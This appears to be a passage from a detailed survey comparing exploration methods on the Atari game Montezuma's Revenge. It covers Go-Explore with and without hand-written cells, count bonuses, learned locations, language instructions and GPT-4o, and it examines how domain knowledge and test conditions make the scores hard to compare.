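The hand-written cells recorded the same four facts in 2021 as in 2019, so the higher average does not come from more knowledge about rooms or keys. The exploration phase ran for 1 billion frames instead of 600 million, and several changes to training probably helped too. In 2019, training on this game cut every reward to 1, whereas the new version preserved the differences between rewards, which encouraged the networks to collect more gems. Some training games also started at the beginning and could run to the full 400,000 frames, so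 a network could practise the repeated levels.

The 2021 networks averaged at least 4.3 points per frame, compared with 2.9 in the 18 million run, so they must have collected points faster as well as survived long enough to repeat many levels.

The researchers also had to fix the scoring software. The game's score display returns to zero after a million points, and the software counted this as a loss of a million. Without the fix, no game could have ended with a recorded score above a million.

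The ratio between the two versions has changed considerably from one set of results to the next:

| Results | Shrunken images | Rooms, keys and levels | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018, tested with random no-ops | 35,410 | 469,209 | 13 |
| Same networks, tested with sticky actions | 19,540 | 72,543 | 3.7 |
| December 2018, trained and tested with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 | 8.3 |
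| 2019 paper | 43,763 | 666,474 | 15 |
| 2021 preprint | 43,791 | 1,731,645 | 40 |

The ratio fell by more than two-thirds when the testers turned on sticky actions, then rose more than tenfold by 2021. The value of domain knowledge is unlikely to have changed that much. The hand-written version's score is very sensitive to anything that affects how many levels an agent can repeat, which better explains the changes. Sticky actions cut that score by 85% but the image version's by only 45%, because an occasional slip loses more points when the agent could otherwise have continued through dozens of levels.

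Pitfall is a useful comparison because its map does not repeat. In 2021, Go-Explore averaged 6,954 points there with cells based on automatically adjusted images and 102,571 with cells based on the room and the explorer's position. The ratio is again about 15, but here the extra points come from treasures that the image version never collected. The room number is especially useful in Pitfall because many rooms look alike. Still, the result shows that simple knowledge of location can greatly raise scores even when a game offers no points for repetition.

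In Montezuma's Revenge, progress through the first three levels is the clearest evidence of what human knowledge contributed. All 50 runs with hand-written cells finished those levels, while none of the 100 runs with image-based cells did. Beyond the third level, scores mainly reflect how reliably and quickly a network repeats what it has learned, and how long the testers let it play.

### The word "solved" in the 2018 announcement

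Lehman and colleagues announced these results in *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore*. They opened by reporting an average score above 400,000 points, individual scores above 2 million and an agent that had reached level 159. They also said in the opening that Go-Explore reliably solved the entire game, meaning its three distinct levels.

All these results came from the version with domain knowledge. The announcement explained this a few paragraphs later and gave a separate score of over 35,000 for the version without it. A reader who stopped at the title or the first scores could easily have assumed the method had solved the game from the screen alone.

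The image version did not solve the game by the announcement's definition. Its exploration phase finished level 1 in 65% of runs, and the networks trained on those runs scored slightly above the human expert. Their score was more than three times the best earlier score without demonstrations, but the image version was still far from finishing level 3.

The highest scores also depended on longer test games. Lehman and colleagues raised the usual time limit to see how far their agents could get, and the record-breaking agent was still alive at the new limit. The video of its game lasts 53 minutes at four times normal speed, so the agent played for about three and a half hours.

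The claim that the game was "solved" had another weakness at first, because the networks had been tested only with random no-ops. The team later added sticky actions to the tests, and then to the training as well. With both changes, the version that used rooms, keys and levels averaged 60% of its original score, and its agents reached level 18. The evidence for "solved" was stronger by mid-December than when the headline appeared, but only for that version.

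### Is this easier to provide than a demonstration?

Ecoffet and colleagues defended their use of domain knowledge as "minimal and easily obtained from pixels". They contrasted it with demonstrations, which require a person to solve the whole task. Because they considered a demonstration the stronger form of knowledge, they found it notable that Go-Explore outscored the agents that had one.

This knowledge is arguably weaker, because the cells record whether the explorer is holding a key but not where the keys are or how to reach them. They also don't specify which doors to open, when to jump or that skulls are deadly. The search had to discover all of this through random actions.

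The score comparison is weaker evidence. Go-Explore's final average was about nine times the 74,500 points that Salimans and Chen's agent earned after learning from a human recording. But their recording did not include the end of level 3, and a human recording that did might have produced a similarly high score. The results show that a complete recording is more useful than an incomplete one, whether a person or a program produced it.

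How easy the knowledge is to provide depends on the task. For Montezuma's Revenge, the programs are short, and anyone can look up a map of a game released in 1984. But counting levels requires already knowing where the level ends. Before Go-Explore, the best agent that had not learned from human play had finished the first level in only one of ten runs, so the designers could not have relied on earlier agents to find the treasure room. On an unfamiliar task, a person might have to do much of the exploring before knowing what to put in the cell.

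People also had to decide which facts to leave out. The four facts in the cell are useful partly because they exclude almost every other detail on the screen, such as ladders, ropes, skulls and laser beams.

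## The same location knowledge in other algorithms

The version of Go-Explore that finished Montezuma's Revenge combined facts about the game with an unusual search algorithm, so its scores alone cannot show which of the two contributed more to them. Other agents used similar facts, above all the explorer's position and room, in different algorithms. One agent, which earned a simple reward for visiting new places, averaged about 12,300 points. Another, which stored its routes and practised following them, averaged about 22,600. Agents could also learn to locate the explorer themselves and score almost as well.

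### Novelty bonuses without a location

Count-based exploration pays an agent a bonus that shrinks with each visit to the same situation. Counting exact screens works badly in Montezuma's Revenge, because a screen counts as new if the skull is a few pixels further along. In *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016), Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a model to estimate how probable each screen is, given the screens so far, and compared its estimate before (ρ) and after (ρ′) it had learned from the current screen:

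pseudo-count = ρ · (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the estimate rises from 1% to 1.09%, the pseudo-count is about 11. An unfamiliar screen raises the estimate by a larger proportion, which gives a lower count and a higher reward. Screens that resemble familiar ones get a high count even if the agent has never seen them.

The score depended heavily on the algorithm that learned from this reward. *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2018) lists an average of 3,439 points for pseudo-counts with a variant of DQN after 100 million frames, but only 142 points for pseudo-counts with A3C after 200 million. Neither agent had any information about the explorer's location.

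An agent could do fairly well even without a novelty reward if it learned effectively from its rare successes. The agent in *Self-Imitation Learning* (2018) trained again on past actions that had earned more than it predicted. It scored 2,500 points, while three agents that used a similar learning method and were rewarded for novelty scored 75 to 273. Random play occasionally reaches the first key, and this agent learned more from those few occasions.

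Burda and colleagues' random network distillation, which rewards an agent for screens that a trained network predicts badly, did much better. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) lists its average as 10,070 points after 16 billion frames, more than eight years of play. In Burda and colleagues' own runs, the same learning algorithm scored 1,797 without the novelty reward. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, the best novelty-driven agents before Go-Explore averaged around 11,500, with a highest score of 17,500. An agent can therefore pass 10,000 points without being given a location, although it may need a lot of training.

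### Learning where the explorer is

Choi and colleagues wanted to count visits to places instead of screens without giving their agent the explorer's position. They reasoned that an agent controls the part of the screen that shows which action it has just taken. The skull in the first room moves the same way whatever the agent does, so its movement doesn't help predict the action.

Their network receives two consecutive frames and divides the picture into a grid of 9 by 9 patches. For each patch, it produces a score for every possible action and a weight for how much that patch should count. The weights add up to 1, and the network combines the scores like this:

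score of an action = Σ (weight of patch · score of that action from the patch)

The agent can check the prediction against the action it took, so no person has to label anything. The network learns to put most of the weight on the patch that contains the explorer, and the agent uses that patch as the explorer's position. In some frames, no patch reveals the action. For example, the joystick has no effect while the explorer is in the middle of a jump. Choi and colleagues therefore added a training term that spreads the weights more evenly in such frames.

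The agent also needs to distinguish the rooms, since the same patch exists in all of them. It turns each screen into 64 numbers by a fixed random calculation and groups similar screens together. If a screen is too far from the average of every existing group, the agent starts a new group. In Montezuma's Revenge, these groups identified the rooms about as well as the room numbers in the emulator's memory would have.

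The last thing the agent tracks is its score so far. In the first room, a score of 0 means that the explorer still has to fetch the key, and a score of 100 means that it has the key and should look for a door. The reward for exploring is then:

bonus = 1/√N

N is the number of times the agent has been at that position, in that group of screens, with that score. The bonus is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Only the bonus depends on the position, so the network that plays the game still takes the screen as its input.

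Choi and colleagues tested which of these facts mattered by training the same learning algorithm, A2C, for 400 million frames with different counts:

| What the agent counted | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 |
| Whole screens, converted to short codes | 412 |
| Group of screens | 15 |
| Group of screens and score so far | 9 |
| Learned position and group of screens | 6,558 |
| Learned position, group of screens and score so far | 6,635 |
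| True position and room from memory, with score so far | 6,600 |

Position accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Replacing the learned position with random coordinates did about as badly as leaving it out. Reading the true position and room from the emulator's memory did not improve results further, even though the learned position was typically one or two patches off. The agent evidently did not need the explorer's exact position, as long as different parts of a room usually had different counts.

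Learned locations did not always work this well. In Private Eye, an Atari game in which many rooms look alike, the agent averaged 5,316 points with learned locations and 24,296 with the true ones. The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge are easier to tell apart, so a method that groups rooms by appearance works better there.

Choi and colleagues then switched to PPO, a newer learning algorithm, and trained for 2 billion frames with sticky actions. The agent, which had learned to find its own position, averaged 11,618 points over three runs, while PPO without the exploration bonus averaged 29. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues cited 11,618 as the best earlier score, which Go-Explore quadrupled using shrunken images.

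People still made some choices for each game. They did not group screens in four games where the scene does not change, and set the threshold for starting a new group to 0.7 in Montezuma's Revenge and 0.55 in Private Eye. They also tuned the balance between the exploration bonus and the game's own reward. These choices carry some information about the game, but much less than a program written to recognise the explorer by its colour.

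### Following stored routes with the location supplied

Guo and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the learned-location agent, went back to reading the explorer's room and coordinates from the emulator's memory. They added the points scored so far, which partly indicate what the explorer has collected, but supplied no list of keys or doors. They then trained two agents for 3.2 billion frames each. One used PPO with a bonus for rarely visited locations and averaged 12,338 points. The other also practised following routes it had stored from earlier games and averaged 22,616.

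The route-following agent works much like Go-Explore, except that it has to play its way back to a place instead of restoring a saved state:

1. It keeps the best route it has found to each group of similar situations, along with the number of visits.
2. At the start of a game, it usually picks a destination at random, with a preference for rarely visited ones. Later in training, it more often picks the destination with the highest score.
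3. It receives the route as a list of locations and earns 0.1 for each one it reaches in order, although it may skip a few.
4. After the last location, it explores at random until the game ends, and stores any new or better routes.

The network receives both the route and its own recent locations, so it still has the supplied information when it plays. Replaying the recorded joystick actions did not work because small timing differences sent the explorer into obstacles.

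Both agents received the same information, so the difference in their scores comes from the algorithm. Guo and colleagues attribute it to how the agents used their keys. After collecting two keys, the explorer can earn points quickly by opening doors in the middle of the level. It then has no keys for the last two doors on the bottom floor and cannot finish the level. An agent that mainly repeats what has scored well will keep making this mistake. The second agent could return to stored routes with fewer points but more keys, and so find the way to the treasure room. The gems there probably make up much of its 10,000-point lead.

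The size of the lead is less certain because the averages come from three runs, and some runs did much better than others by finding large rewards early. Guo and colleagues report using sticky actions, but Ecoffet and colleagues write that they did not.

Guo and colleagues also replaced the location read from the game's memory with the learned one from Choi and colleagues. The learned version could not distinguish the dark rooms on the bottom floor, so they gave the network the screens along each route and used the learned locations only to count visits and check progress. The agent still reached the second level and scored over 20,000 points, so learning the location reduced its performance only a little, as with the simple bonus.

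Agents given more information did not always score higher. Liu and colleagues built a hierarchical agent that received the explorer's location and inventory, among other facts, and Guo and colleagues list its score as 11,000 after 2 billion frames. *Deep Abstract Q-Networks* also used an expert's description of the game. Its agent outperformed DQN and learned to backtrack, which earlier agents had not done.

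### Go-Explore without saved states

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues tested a version of Go-Explore that did not restore saved states during exploration. It averaged 97,728 points after 12 billion frames with sticky actions. Its cells recorded the same four hand-written facts as before, but on a coarser grid of 9 by 9 squares in each room. Ecoffet and colleagues took this grid size from Guo and colleagues because it had worked better in early trials.

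The rule for choosing cells contained less knowledge than in the version with saved states. It no longer favoured cells with more keys or on later levels:

weight = 1 / (0.5 · steps spent in the cell + 1)

On the other hand, the playing network depends more on the hand-written cells than do the networks trained in Go-Explore's usual robustification phase, which need only the screen. The playing network also receives the next cell on its route as an input. When tested, it follows the route to the highest-scoring cell in the archive, so a program has to keep track of the explorer's cell during the test.

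The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the route and 3 for the final one. It may skip up to nine cells, which lets it find shortcuts. If the agent takes longer than expected to reach the next cell, the algorithm makes its actions more random, so it can get unstuck without behaving randomly on parts of the route it already knows.

Once the agent reaches its target cell, it explores with random actions half the time. Otherwise, it uses its network to head for another cell, such as a neighbouring one that is not yet in the archive. A network that has learned to jump over a hazard can use that skill in a new place, whereas random actions must succeed by luck each time. By the end of training, exploring with the network had discovered over four times as many cells as random actions had.

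Ecoffet and colleagues compared this agent with a version of Guo and colleagues' agent that used the same cells. After 3.2 billion frames, their own agent was about 18,000 points ahead. Both agents had the same knowledge and amount of training, so this is good evidence that the algorithm mattered. However, the algorithms differed in exploration method, settings and use of routes, and the comparison does not show which difference produced the extra points.

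The 97,728 points are far below the 1,731,645 that Go-Explore averaged with the same kind of facts and saved states. Part of the difference comes from an emulator fault that stops the explorer from moving to the next level when it is on its last life. The agent had learned to sacrifice lives as a shortcut, so it often reached the treasure room on its last one. Ecoffet and colleagues avoided the fault by ending this agent's games at the first death. This gives it much less chance to repeat the later levels, where most of Go-Explore's points come from. At roughly 12,500 points per level, the agent finished about eight levels. Its score was also still rising when training stopped.

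### A count bonus with Go-Explore's cells in robotics

Ecoffet and colleagues compared Go-Explore with a count bonus most directly in their simulated robot arm experiment. The arm had four shelves in front of it, two of them behind latched doors, and earned a reward only when the object was on the correct shelf.

The hand-written cells tracked the gripper and the object, and distinguished touching the object from grasping it. For the shelves with doors, they also recorded the positions of the door and the latch. All of this information came from the simulator's internal state. The researchers gave the same cells to a PPO agent, which earned a bonus of 1/√n for entering a cell, where n was the number of games, including the current one, in which it had entered that cell.

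The PPO agent found no reward in any of its 40 runs of 2 billion frames each. Go-Explore's exploration phase found successful action sequences for all four shelves within 20 million frames. Go-Explore also had to train networks to perform the task reliably, but each of its successful runs used less training in total than the failed PPO runs.

The count bonus did lead the arm to the object. In all 20 PPO runs that Ecoffet and colleagues examined, the gripper had touched and grasped the object at least once. In 18 of them, though, it had visited the cells for grasping less than a tenth as often as those for touching. The agent had an incentive to grasp the object again, but its random exploratory actions kept making it fail. Go-Explore could save the state in which the gripper had just grasped the object and continue from there.

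This result does not carry over directly to Montezuma's Revenge. The control agent failed at grasping, which required coordinating nine joints and gave no points for partial progress, whereas the game uses a joystick and gives points for keys and doors along the way. A count bonus using the explorer's true location did not fail in the game; it averaged 12,338 points in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Ecoffet and colleagues did not train a count-based agent on the game with their own cells, so their results don't show how far a simple bonus would get with information about keys and levels.

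In the robotics test, Go-Explore could remember promising places and return to them by restoring a saved state. The PPO agent could do neither, so the comparison shows that good cells alone were not enough, but it cannot show whether an archive without saved states would have solved the task.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

Researchers at DeepMind meanwhile built general agents that received no location from a person or from memory. Never Give Up rewards an agent for screens that differ from those it has seen earlier in the same game, and adds a longer-term reward for screens unfamiliar across all its games. It compares screens using features that a network learns by predicting the agent's actions, much as Choi and colleagues' network learned the explorer's position. Guo and colleagues list its average score on Montezuma's Revenge as 10,400 points after 35 billion frames.

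Using hand-made features that included the explorer's location and inventory raised the algorithm's score by 44%, to 15,000, with the same amount of training. This effect of game knowledge is larger than the effect of supplying the true location in Choi and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the hand-made features covered more than location.

Agent57, which followed in 2020, added a way to learn which of many exploring and reward-seeking policies to use at a given stage of training. It beat the human benchmark in every game of the standard Atari set, but on Montezuma's Revenge it scored 9,352 points, slightly less than Never Give Up, even after 100 billion frames of training. Go-Explore with shrunken images averaged 43,791 after about 30 billion. On Pitfall, Agent57 scored 18,756 points and Go-Explore scored 6,954. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that Agent57 had easier test conditions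 because its games did not include sticky actions.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggested extending Go-Explore by learning the cells. Guo and colleagues' experiment with learned locations is close to that idea, since it groups situations by features that no person wrote. Its agent scored over 20,000, about twice as much as either general agent, although the agents differ in much more than their features.

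### How much came from the features?

The most informative comparisons change either the information or the algorithm and leave the other roughly the same:

| Change | What stayed the same | Average scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From whole screens to learned location | A2C with a count bonus | 412 to 6,635 | 16 |
| From learned to true location | A2C with a count bonus | 6,635 to 6,600 | 1 |
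| From learned to hand-made features | Never Give Up | 10,400 to 15,000 | 1.4 |
| From a count bonus to stored routes | Location from memory | 12,338 to 22,616 | 1.8 |
| From playing the way back to saved states | Facts about location, keys and level | 97,728 to 1,731,645 | 18 |

Knowing the explorer's location helped agents that counted visits a great deal, but it mattered much less whether a person supplied it, because an agent could learn the location on this game well enough to get the same benefit. The facts about keys and levels in Go-Explore's hand-written cells are therefore a larger human contribution than the location. Neither Choi and colleagues' agent nor Guo and colleagues' main agent received those facts directly.

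The ratio of 18 in the last row overestimates what saved states contribute, because the lower-scoring agent's game ended at its first death. That agent also used a different rule for choosing cells. The ratio of 1.8 for stored routes is a more reliable estimate of an algorithm's effect, because most of those points came from the first level and neither agent could restore a saved state.

Go-Explore with shrunken images is the clearest evidence that the algorithm can matter more than location knowledge. It had no separate record of the explorer's position or room, yet it scored 43,791 points, about twice as many as Guo and colleagues' agent and over three times as many as the count bonus with the true location. Some of that lead comes from saving states and exploring a game without randomness. Even with those advantages, the image version almost never got past the second level, while the same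 basic algorithm, when given facts about rooms, keys and levels, reached the end of the third level in every run.

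## Written instructions and pretrained models

Go-Explore's designers had to code every fact they gave it about rooms, keys and levels, but people can also instruct an agent in plain English. Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to follow written instructions through Montezuma's Revenge, and it scored 3,500 points. More recent models learn what keys and doors are from huge collections of text and images before they are shown the game. One such model, GPT-4o, identified fetching the key as a goal but scored zero.

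### Sixty instructions for eight rooms

Kaplan and colleagues wrote a list of 60 instructions, 21 of them for the first room. The instructions direct the explorer down the ladder, across the rope and round to the key, then back to the right-hand door. They then cover seven more rooms, where the explorer collects a sword, a second key and a torch. Every instruction is one of 18 fixed sentences, such as "Get the key" or "Go between the lasers".

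The agent works on one instruction at a time. When it completes one, it earns a small reward on top of the game's score and moves on to the next. The network that chooses the actions receives the current instruction along with four recent screens, so it can apply what it learned about an instruction in one room to another. Kaplan and colleagues saw signs of this during training. The agent struggled to climb down its first ladder because it had to learn to keep pressing in the same direction, but it often climbed down later ones on the first try.

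The list gave the agent more help than h-DQN got from its object detector, which supplied six possible subgoals but not their order.

### How the agent recognised a completed instruction

Before the agent started playing, Kaplan and colleagues trained two networks to match sentences with screens. One turns a pair of consecutive frames into ten numbers, f. The other is an LSTM that processes the sentence word by word and also produces ten numbers, s. The agent treats the instruction as complete when:

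f · s > 0

The dot product multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. For example, with lists of two numbers instead of ten, a pair of frames might become (2, 1). If "Go to the left side of the room" is (1, 0), "Go to the bottom of the room" is (0, 1) and "Get the key" is (−1, 0.5), the results are 2, 1 and −1.5. The two positive results mean that the explorer has reached the bottom left, and the negative one means that it has not picked up the key. Kaplan and colleagues chose this measure because several sentences can be true of the same frames.

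The networks needed labelled examples, and none existed, so the researchers played through the game several times and saved 15,000 frames for training, plus 3,000 from a separate playthrough for testing. They also wrote a program that located objects by comparing parts of the screen with stored images, and used it to list the instructions that each series of frames satisfied.

The agent could follow English sentences only because people had built an object detector for this game. The agent acquired the detector's knowledge through the labels.

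### A room left out of training

To test whether the networks had learned what the sentences meant or had only memorised positions, Kaplan and colleagues removed every frame of the second room from the training data, retrained the networks and tested them on a playthrough that included that room. The error rate was about 0.13%, compared with 0.20% when the training data included the room. These rates treat the published figures as fractions, although the table labels them as percentages.

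This suggests that the networks could recognise a ladder in a new place. But most of the 18 sentences are false at any moment, so a network that always answered "not complete" would also have a low error rate. The researchers compared their networks with this kind of simple guessing in an earlier test on Breakout, but they report no such comparison for Montezuma's Revenge.

The test also covered only the recognition of completed instructions. The agent that played the game had four instructions for the second room and could practise there. Kaplan and colleagues argue that language helped it through unfamiliar screens, but they report no score for an agent in a room where it hadn't trained. They also didn't test new wordings, such as "grab the key".

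### What the instructions added to the score

The agent scored 500 points after 10 million frames, compared with 76.4 for the best of the other methods the researchers tested. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, above the top score of 2,500 on OpenAI Gym's public leaderboard. An A3C agent without instructions still scored zero after more than 200 million frames. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are unequal, since only their agent received instructions.

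Much of the benefit may have come from having subgoals, whether or not sentences described them. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching locations they had picked by hand in the first room. It averaged 400 points and consistently got out of the room. The rewards covered only that room, so the 400 cannot be compared directly with the 3,500. A fairer test would have given one agent the 60 sentences and another the same 60 targets as positions on the screen.

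An agent could also do as well without instructions. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the best run of Bellemare and colleagues' novelty-seeking agent scored 6,600 after 100 million frames. After 10 million frames, that agent had explored as deeply as Kaplan and colleagues' agent.

Instructions can hold an agent back. In Breakout, a reward for keeping the paddle under the ball more than tripled the early score, but by the end of training the agent did worse than one without the reward. The researchers think this was partly because the ball later moves too fast for the paddle to stay under it.

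Kaplan and colleagues' main argument for language is that people who can't program could use it to instruct a robot. Such people could write the sentences, but somebody also had to supply the labelled frames. Kaplan and colleagues expect this to be easier outside games because large collections of labelled photographs already exist.

### GPT-4o with a list of actions

Pretrained models make that labelling unnecessary. A vision-language model, a network trained on large amounts of text and images, can answer questions about a picture. In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) tested a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven Atari games, most with rare rewards. Their prompt contained four screens covering just over a second of play, a list of the available actions and the question of which action the model would take to beat the game. It did not name the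 game or mention keys.

In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o correctly identified the key as the goal, but it could not manage the timing and momentum needed to reach it. The table compares its scores on four of the games with those of Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, after different amounts of training.

| Game | GPT-4o, no training on the game | Rainbow, 250,000 steps | Rainbow, 2.5 million steps | Rainbow, 25 million steps | Human |
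|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0 | 50 | 544 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | −158 | −26 | −7 | −7 | 6,464 |
| Freeway | 21 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 64 | 199 | 2,405 | 3,351 |

GPT-4o's general knowledge helped when the right actions were simple. In Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road mostly by moving up, GPT-4o did better than Rainbow had after 250,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, GPT-4o's knowledge of keys earned it no points, while Rainbow, which was never told what a key was, eventually averaged more points than the first key and door are worth.

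Sasso and colleagues call this a "knowing–doing gap". Their set-up made the doing especially hard. GPT-4o chose each action separately, and the prompt included no plan or record of earlier attempts, so it could not learn from a fatal jump.

Memory alone might not have been enough. Sasso and colleagues also tested language models on a grid of 25 squares, where timing did not matter and the prompt listed the moves so far. The models almost always reached the reward when its location was known. When they had to search for it, GPT-4 found it in 70% to 84% of games, depending on the prompt, and the older GPT-3.5 in fewer than half. The models often went back to squares they had already checked. Montezuma's Revenge requires a much longer search, as well as precise control.

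### Dividing the work with another algorithm

Sasso and colleagues then combined GPT-4o with a PPO agent. At random moments during training, GPT-4o takes control for a set number of steps, and the PPO agent then continues from the resulting state. In Freeway, the combination learned much faster than PPO alone, and faster than PPO with the novelty reward of Burda and colleagues. These results come from five runs of 100,000 steps each.

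Sasso and colleagues chose Freeway because they knew that GPT-4o's strategy worked there and that the controls were easy. They present the result as an upper limit on what to expect, and they did not try the method on Montezuma's Revenge. The method would probably help much less there, since the model would have to lead the explorer somewhere useful, which it had failed to do on its own.

Another option is to use the model to choose where to explore and a different method to control the game. Sasso and colleagues describe Intelligent Go-Explore, which Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune published in 2025. It uses GPT-4 to pick promising states to return to, whereas the original Go-Explore used hand-written rules. Sasso and colleagues cite no score for it on Montezuma's Revenge.

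### Understanding or a remembered walkthrough

GPT-4o's knowledge came from people, even though nobody wrote an object detector or a list of subgoals for it. Some of that knowledge is general, such as the fact that keys open doors, which appears in many stories and pictures and helps in any game with keys and doors. The model may also have learned from walkthroughs of Montezuma's Revenge or from research papers, such as the one in which Kaplan and colleagues printed their 60-step route through eight rooms in an appendix.

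Contamination, the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data, cannot have inflated a score of zero. But if a model did start to score, a memorized walkthrough would have given it much of what a demonstration provides, except the exact timing of the jumps. GPT-4o chose the key as its goal, but this does not show whether it drew on a walkthrough, because a person who had never seen the game might guess the same.

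*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) checks for contamination in Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, by asking the model for routes directly. The researchers used each game's walkthrough to map its locations, then asked the model how to get from one to another without showing it the game. An answer counted only if it contained the exact sequence of moves. Accuracy for Ludicorp, one of the better-remembered games, was 19.7%, and the researchers attribute even this to common commands such as "go south" matching by chance. They conclude that their agent explored the games rather than recalling them.

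Such a strict test can miss partial memorization. A model might have learned which room contains the torch in Montezuma's Revenge without being able to reproduce the route there, and that information alone would shorten its search.

Changing the game can test what prior knowledge a pretrained model relies on. The 2025 modifications that shuffle items among rooms would make a remembered walkthrough as unreliable as a memorised demonstration. Redrawing the key and the skull as unfamiliar shapes would show how much the model depends on recognising everyday objects.

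Entirely new rooms would be a stronger test. Kaplan and colleagues could remove a room from their training data, but outside researchers can't do that with GPT-4o. They would have to design rooms that had never been published. New rooms might be harder, so people or an agent without pretraining should play both the original and new rooms. If the model's score fell much more than theirs, it probably relied on memory in the original game.

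### Newer models and game-playing programs

None of the leading models of 2026 appears to have a published score on Montezuma's Revenge. Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AtariBench*, tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several others on 20 Atari games, but not on this one. They wanted games whose scoring a person could work out from a 30-second clip, which ruled out those with sparse feedback. Although the emulator paused while the models chose their actions, agents each trained on a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games for which Fu and colleagues had such agents.

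The newer models had more trouble with movement than with recognising objects. With a low reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was on the screen but only 69% of questions about how things were moving. GPT-5.4 scored 91% and 74% respectively. This weakness would matter when jumping over the skull. But the prompts explained the aim of each game, so the results don't show whether the models could have worked it out from the screen, as GPT-4o did with the key.

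Instead of choosing every action itself, a model can also write a program that plays the game. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 browser games, none of them Atari games. The models had to write code to locate the objects on the screen, which people did for h-DQN, and to decide what to do. Even when Tong and colleagues supplied working detection code, the 13 models averaged only 0.34 for strategy and the best scored 0.56, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 1.

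In *Code to Control* (2026), programs written by a language model outscored PPO on six Atari games, including Pong, but PPO had trained for only 100,000 steps. PPO trained that briefly would be a very weak baseline on Montezuma's Revenge, where Rainbow still had no points after 250,000 steps.

Contamination is easier to judge in programs because people can read them. If the code sends the explorer to fixed positions in rooms the model hasn't seen, that would suggest the model remembered a map. A program that searches the screen for a key and then plans a route could still work after somebody moved the key.

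GPT-4o's score of zero is probably a poor guide to what the newest models could do. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes a September 2026 run in which OpenAI's flagship model finished Portal, a 3D puzzle game. The game paused while the model planned its moves, and the model received the player's position as well as screenshots. CozyBlaze, the enthusiast who set up the run, cautions against treating it as a benchmark. Portal's solutions are widely available, so memory could have helped there too.

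## Whether the scores can be compared

The agents tested on Montezuma's Revenge received different knowledge, had different access to the emulator and were tested differently, yet charts of progress usually put all their scores on one axis, from DQN's zero to Go-Explore's hundreds of thousands. Comparing two scores can show the effect of one of these differences only if the agents were otherwise alike, and few pairs are even nearly alike.

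| Method | Knowledge supplied | Restores saved states | Randomness in training | Randomness at test | Game frames | Score | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None | No | Probably no-ops | No-ops | 200 million | 0 | First room |
| h-DQN | Six objects, and a test for reaching them | No | Not stated | Not stated | About 17 million | About 400 | Door of the first room |
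| Ape-X DQfD | Five recorded games | No | Probably no-ops | No-ops | — | 29,384 | End of level 1 |
| YouTube method | Videos of play | No | Probably no-ops | No-ops | — | 58,175 | End of level 1 |
| Backward algorithm | One recorded game | Yes | Slightly random actions | Unclear | 50 billion | 74,500, in one game | Probably level 3 |
| Random network distillation | None | No | Probably sticky actions | Sticky actions | 16 billion | 10,070 | End of level 1, in one run out of ten |
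| Count bonus with learned location | None | No | Sticky actions | Sticky actions | 2 billion | 11,618 | — |
| Stored routes, by Guo and colleagues | Position and room | No | Disputed | Disputed | 3.2 billion | 22,616 | Treasure room of level 1 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken images, 2019 | None in the cells | Yes | None in the search, both kinds afterwards | Both kinds | About 25 billion | 43,763 | End of level 1, or level 2 for one network in five |
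| Go-Explore with rooms, keys and levels, 2019 | Position, room, level and keys | Yes | None in the search, both kinds afterwards | Both kinds | About 11 billion | 666,474 | 49.7 levels on average |
| Go-Explore without saved states, 2021 | Position, room, level and keys | No | Sticky actions | Both kinds | 12 billion | 97,728 | About eight levels, judging by the score |

Entries marked "probably" rely on a remark by Ecoffet and colleagues that most rival agents also faced randomness throughout training. The h-DQN figure assumes four game frames per step. The totals for the 2019 versions of Go-Explore include the searches needed to produce ten recordings and the training of one network.

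### Which pairs are close

The two 2019 versions of Go-Explore are the most closely matched pair. The researchers gave both the same access to the emulator and ran the same tests on them, and the higher-scoring version used fewer frames. The main difference between them is knowledge of the game, although the researchers also used a different rule to choose each version's recordings.

Random network distillation can also be usefully compared with the count bonus that uses a learned location, because neither agent was given the explorer's position and both were tested with sticky actions. Their scores are within about 15% of each other, but random network distillation trained for eight times as long. This suggests that learning the location reduces the training needed, though we can't tell from these results which method would score higher after equal training.

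The backward algorithm and Go-Explore with rooms, keys and levels both trained their networks in the same way, but Go-Explore's ninefold lead can't be attributed to any single difference between them. Go-Explore learned from ten recordings instead of one, and only its recordings included the end of level 3. Its score is also an average under sticky actions, while the backward algorithm's 74,500 comes from a single game.

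Comparing Go-Explore without saved states to the stored-route agent took more care. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues used a result that Guo and colleagues had reported for a version with the same cells as Go-Explore, which was higher than the 22,616 points in the table. They also avoided comparing the learning curves. Guo and colleagues' curve averages all the games played in training, including those in which the agent headed for a low-scoring place to explore. Go-Explore's curve covers only test games in which the agent headed for its highest-scoring cell, so it would have looked better even if the two agents had been equally good.

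The disagreement over whether Guo and colleagues used sticky actions does not undermine the result, because if they did not, their stored-route agent had the easier task and still scored lower.

### Different kinds of randomness

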